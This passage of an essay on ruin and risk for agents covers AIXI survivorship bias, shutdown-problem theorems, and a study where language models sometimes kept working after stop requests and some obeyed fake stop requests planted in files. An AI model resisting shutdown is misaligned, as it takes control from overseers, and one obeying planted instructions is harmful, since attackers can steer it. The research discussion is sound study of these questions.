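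An agent's own survival can mislead it too. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. They prove that each time AIXI survives a risk, it considers the true, dangerous environment less likely relative to an otherwise identical safe one. Its estimate of the probability of dying on its present course eventually approaches zero, whatever the true probability is.

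Suppose an agent initially thinks it equally likely that its world is safe or that it has a 1% chance of killing the agent at each step. After surviving 500 steps, the agent puts the probability of the dangerous world at 0.7%. This reasoning is sound, but if 1,000 such agents start in dangerous worlds, about seven survive that long, and all seven are wrongly confident that their world is safe. But an agent that always avoids a cliff never becomes convinced that jumping is safe. Records of other agents' failures can correct the survivors' mistake, because they include the histories that ended in death.

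### Actions that cannot be made smaller

A surgeon can't perform a tenth of an operation, and an agent either sends an email or doesn't. Taking an all-or-nothing action less often is a poor substitute for a smaller stake. If a player stakes 5% of their wealth on every toss of the 60% coin, their wealth grows by 0.9% per toss. If they instead stake half of it on a randomly chosen tenth of the tosses, the average stake is the same, but their wealth shrinks by 0.3% per toss, averaged over all tosses. The loss from fluctuations grows with the square of the stake, so a stake ten times as large makes that loss 100 times as large on each toss they bet on, while the number of bets falls only to a tenth.

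The forum essay *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* uses the coin flip that raises wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40% to argue against risk neutrality when many lives are at stake. But a decision that might kill everyone is closer to Russian roulette, because nobody can reduce the stake to a quarter, as a bettor on the coin can.

Engineers can often limit the risk of an action in other ways, however. They can install an update on 1% of machines first, or keep a backup so that a deletion is reversible. A larger reserve also helps if the possible loss is a fixed amount, since a compulsory 50-dollar bet is half of 100 dollars but only 1% of 5,000. But a small trial can miss losses that arise only at full scale, as happened with the crowded trades of 1998. Some actions, such as publishing a password, can't be tried on a small scale at all, because posting it on even one public website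 exposes it to everyone.

### Losses larger than the budget

The shareholders of a limited company can lose only what they invested. Creditors bear any further losses, so the law does not limit the total loss. The founders may be able to start another business, as LTCM's partners did.

This limit can make bad gambles attractive. Suppose a company with 100 dollars can take a fifty-fifty gamble that gains 200 dollars or loses 1,000. The gamble loses 400 dollars on average, but the owners gain 50 because they can lose only 100. An agent has the same incentive if its penalty stops growing once its budget is gone. A program with 100 dollars of computing credit can delete records worth a million dollars, so its credit doesn't measure the harm it can do.

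Many harms caused by agents are bounded, and insurance or compensation can cover them. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, distinguish such harms from those that spread through a whole system. A ruined gambler can earn another stake because the rest of society is still there, but nothing outside humanity could restore it after extinction. Taleb and colleagues also argue that destroying a whole system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the remaining nine-tenths can recover.

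### Shutdown as a false case of ruin

In gambling and insurance, ruin is when play stops. If a designer applies this definition directly to an agent, switching the agent off counts as ruin. *Fractal AI* (2018) comes close to doing this. Its most basic reward is 1 when the agent's actions can still affect the system and 0 when the agent is "dead", and the algorithm must avoid dead states no matter what.

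The effect of such a definition depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues show that the death of an agent like AIXI is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with a reward of zero. If two actions earn 0.8 and 0.6 per step, the agent prefers either to death. Subtracting 1 from both rewards makes them −0.2 and −0.4, and the agent now prefers death, although it still ranks the two actions in the same order. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous, but admit that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk.

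An agent may resist shutdown even if its reward function has no term for survival. Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that, under some fairly weak conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. In one example, an agent that wants to discover facts would rather discover 101 at the second step than 50 at the first. If it expects to be shut down after the first step, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and discover 101 at the second. More patient agents will give up more facts at the first step to prevent the shutdown.

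The delivery robot preferred the safe route only if it gave enough weight to future trips, but that same weight also gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. This complicates the argument that long horizons make agents careful.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes that such theorems show a danger of catastrophe. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may be harmful. Suppose an agent expects to gain 10 points by continuing but sees a 1% chance of causing harm worth −500 points instead. The expected value of continuing is about 5 points. If people ask the agent to stop in 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones, a request raises the probability of danger to about 15%. The expected value of continuing then falls to about −68 points, so the agent should stop.

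Thorstad adds that an agent may care about human preferences directly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem. It argues that we learn little about how an agent will behave with the values it has from how it would behave under most rearrangements of those values.

The reply about evidence requires the agent to count harm to people as a loss and to trust the person's judgement. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that shared goals are not always enough. An AI with the same payoffs as a rational human can still have a reason to avoid shutdown, because each may have information the other lacks.

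In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how often seven language models kept working after being asked to stop. They inserted requests into 150 recorded programming tasks and sessions, using six wordings at ten points in each, and gave the models a way to check that a request was genuine. Between 0% and 11.7% of responses failed to comply, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Some models refused or delayed even after confirming the request. Their stated reasons included putting the task first and being nearly finished, but many responses gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

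When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking, Claude Fable 5's rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen 3.8 27B's from 11.7% to 47.5%. They also hid 32 fake requests in files that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of them, while Qwen stopped for none. An attacker could use fake requests to disable an agent, so stopping is not always the safe response. These were ordinary programming tasks, so the results are weak evidence about what a model would do if continuing could cause a catastrophe.

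One proposed remedy is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad objects that this can make them miss chances to achieve more. If such an agent can press a button that gives it three more steps, it will press it only about half the time, however much it could achieve in those steps. It would also have no reason to take the delivery robot's safe route merely to last longer.

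Its designer would have to include the danger to the crowd directly in the reward, which is a better way to define the barrier anyway. Switching off the robot leaves some parcels undelivered, but an injury to someone in the crowd may be permanent, so only the injury should count as reaching the barrier. Shutdown should count as a loss only to the extent that it harms people, as it can with the driverless car on a motorway. *Human Control* (2023) accordingly includes a condition called caution, which requires the expected utility of shutting the system down to be at least zero.

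### Copies that fail together

A single gambler does not receive the average return of many parallel players. A developer, however, can run thousands of copies of one model, so losing one copy may not matter much. Biologists have studied when this kind of averaging works.

A desert plant leaves the most offspring in a good year if all its seeds germinate, but a drought could then kill them all. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* describes how such plants keep some seeds dormant in the soil even when conditions are good. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting fewer offspring on average to reduce the variation between generations. It works because a lineage's yearly growth factors multiply, so its long-run growth depends on their geometric mean.

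*Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) compares a safe strategy that always yields 1.8 offspring with a risky one that yields 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability. The risky strategy yields 2 on average, so a large population of risk-takers doubles every generation if each individual's luck is independent. If they all share the same good or bad year, a typical pair of years, one bad and one good, multiplies the population by 0.2 × 3.8 = 0.76, or about 0.87 per year.

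The table shows the typical size of a large population after ten generations, as a multiple of its starting size, assuming unlimited space and food. In the last row, 11% of each generation takes the risk.

| Strategy | Independent luck | Shared luck |
|---|---|---|
| All safe | 357 | 357 |
| All risky | 1,024 | 0.25 |
| 11% risky, 89% safe | 404 | 380 |

The 11% is the Kelly fraction for this gamble, with the safe strategy in place of cash. *Optimal growth in an uncertain environment* (Cavallero, 2023) makes the same connection between Kelly's horse races and bacteria that switch between two forms. It also points out that fluctuations can wipe out a population however high its growth rate is.

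In Haaland and colleagues' simulations, almost all individuals evolved to take the risk when their luck was independent, but they evolved to play safe when they shared the same luck and made one choice per lifetime. With ten choices per lifetime, they took the risk even when luck was shared, because good and bad results mostly averaged out before they reproduced. By the paper's formula, the risky strategy's long-run growth factor per choice is 0.87 with one choice, 1.78 with five and 1.91 with ten, compared with 1.8 for the safe strategy. Splitting one large decision into several independent small ones can therefore help almost as much as having independent copies.

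Copies of a language model share the same weights, so an input that misleads one will often mislead the others. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. On average one copy fails per day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the developer can replace the few copies that fail each day, but if they all have the same cause, no copies fail on most days and all 1,000 fail at once about every three years.

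Independent failures are better than failures with a shared cause only if each failure stays local. If a single failing copy could cause a catastrophe for everyone, the chance of catastrophe on a given day is 63% with independent failures and 0.1% with a shared cause. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains how a lineage can produce different kinds of offspring so that one event does not affect them all, which biologists call diversifying bet-hedging. A developer can similarly run several different models so that a service does not fail completely, but this can make catastrophe more likely if any one of the models could cause it alone.

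### The precautionary argument and its critics

Taleb and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for harm that is irreversible and can spread through an entire system. The harm from permanent destruction continues forever, so they treat it as infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They add that taking a small risk of ruin once looks acceptable, but someone who keeps taking it will eventually be ruined.

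They therefore put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action. Evidence of ruin comes too late to be useful. Doubts about a risk model call for more caution because they make extreme outcomes more plausible. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants, but not to small amounts of nuclear power, whose accidents they consider local.

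The argument about repetition holds only if the chance of ruin does not fall too quickly from one bet to the next, as Brown states in *Gambler's Ruin*. The claim of infinite harm is harder to defend. Suppose humanity faces an unavoidable extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 every year. Its expected future is then 10,000 years, and an action with a one in a million chance of causing extinction shortens that future by 0.01 years on average. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 80 million years of human life, an enormous loss, but one we can still compare with others. The harm is infinite only if humanity's expected future is infinite, which requires the yearly risk to fall towards zero.

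A more basic objection is that inaction can also lead to ruin. Suppose an asteroid has a one in a million chance of destroying humanity this century. A deflection system would cut that to 1 in 10 million but add a 1 in 100 million chance of an equally destructive accident. Building it makes extinction about nine times less likely. But if every non-zero chance of extinction carries an infinite penalty, both options carry the same infinite penalty, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. A logarithmic objective has the same problem if it assigns extinction an infinite penalty.

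Taleb and colleagues reply to a weaker version of this objection, that nothing is ever totally safe. They say that crossing the road does not endanger humanity and that life has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years, so one can treat ordinary risks as practically zero. This answers the charge that their principle forbids everything. But they also acknowledge past mass extinctions, so the natural risk is not zero. The long record of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if life had gone extinct, nobody would be here to examine the record.

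Supporters of modified crops argue that rejecting them could cause famine. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and argue that bad economic and agricultural policies cause hunger. Their reply may work for crops, but it doesn't apply when the rejected technology would itself reduce a risk of extinction. They also generally prefer removing the source of a threat to adding a new intervention, but removing the threat of an asteroid requires an intervention.

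One way to repair the rule is to rank options by their probability of ruin and consider other benefits only to break ties. This ranking is non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of a lesser good can make up for any loss of a greater one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities of this kind. The ranking favours the deflection system, but an agent that followed it would also give up any benefit, however large, to reduce the chance of ruin by one in a trillion. Nobody can estimate such small differences reliably, so estimation errors would often decide the choice.

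Insurers avoid this by setting an acceptable probability of ruin and comparing the benefits of the options that meet it. Someone has to choose that limit and estimate each option's probability of ruin, and Taleb and colleagues doubt that such estimates are possible for complex systems. They ask whether harm could spread through the whole system, which is easier to answer than how likely it is to do so. The answer can help identify which actions need a limit.
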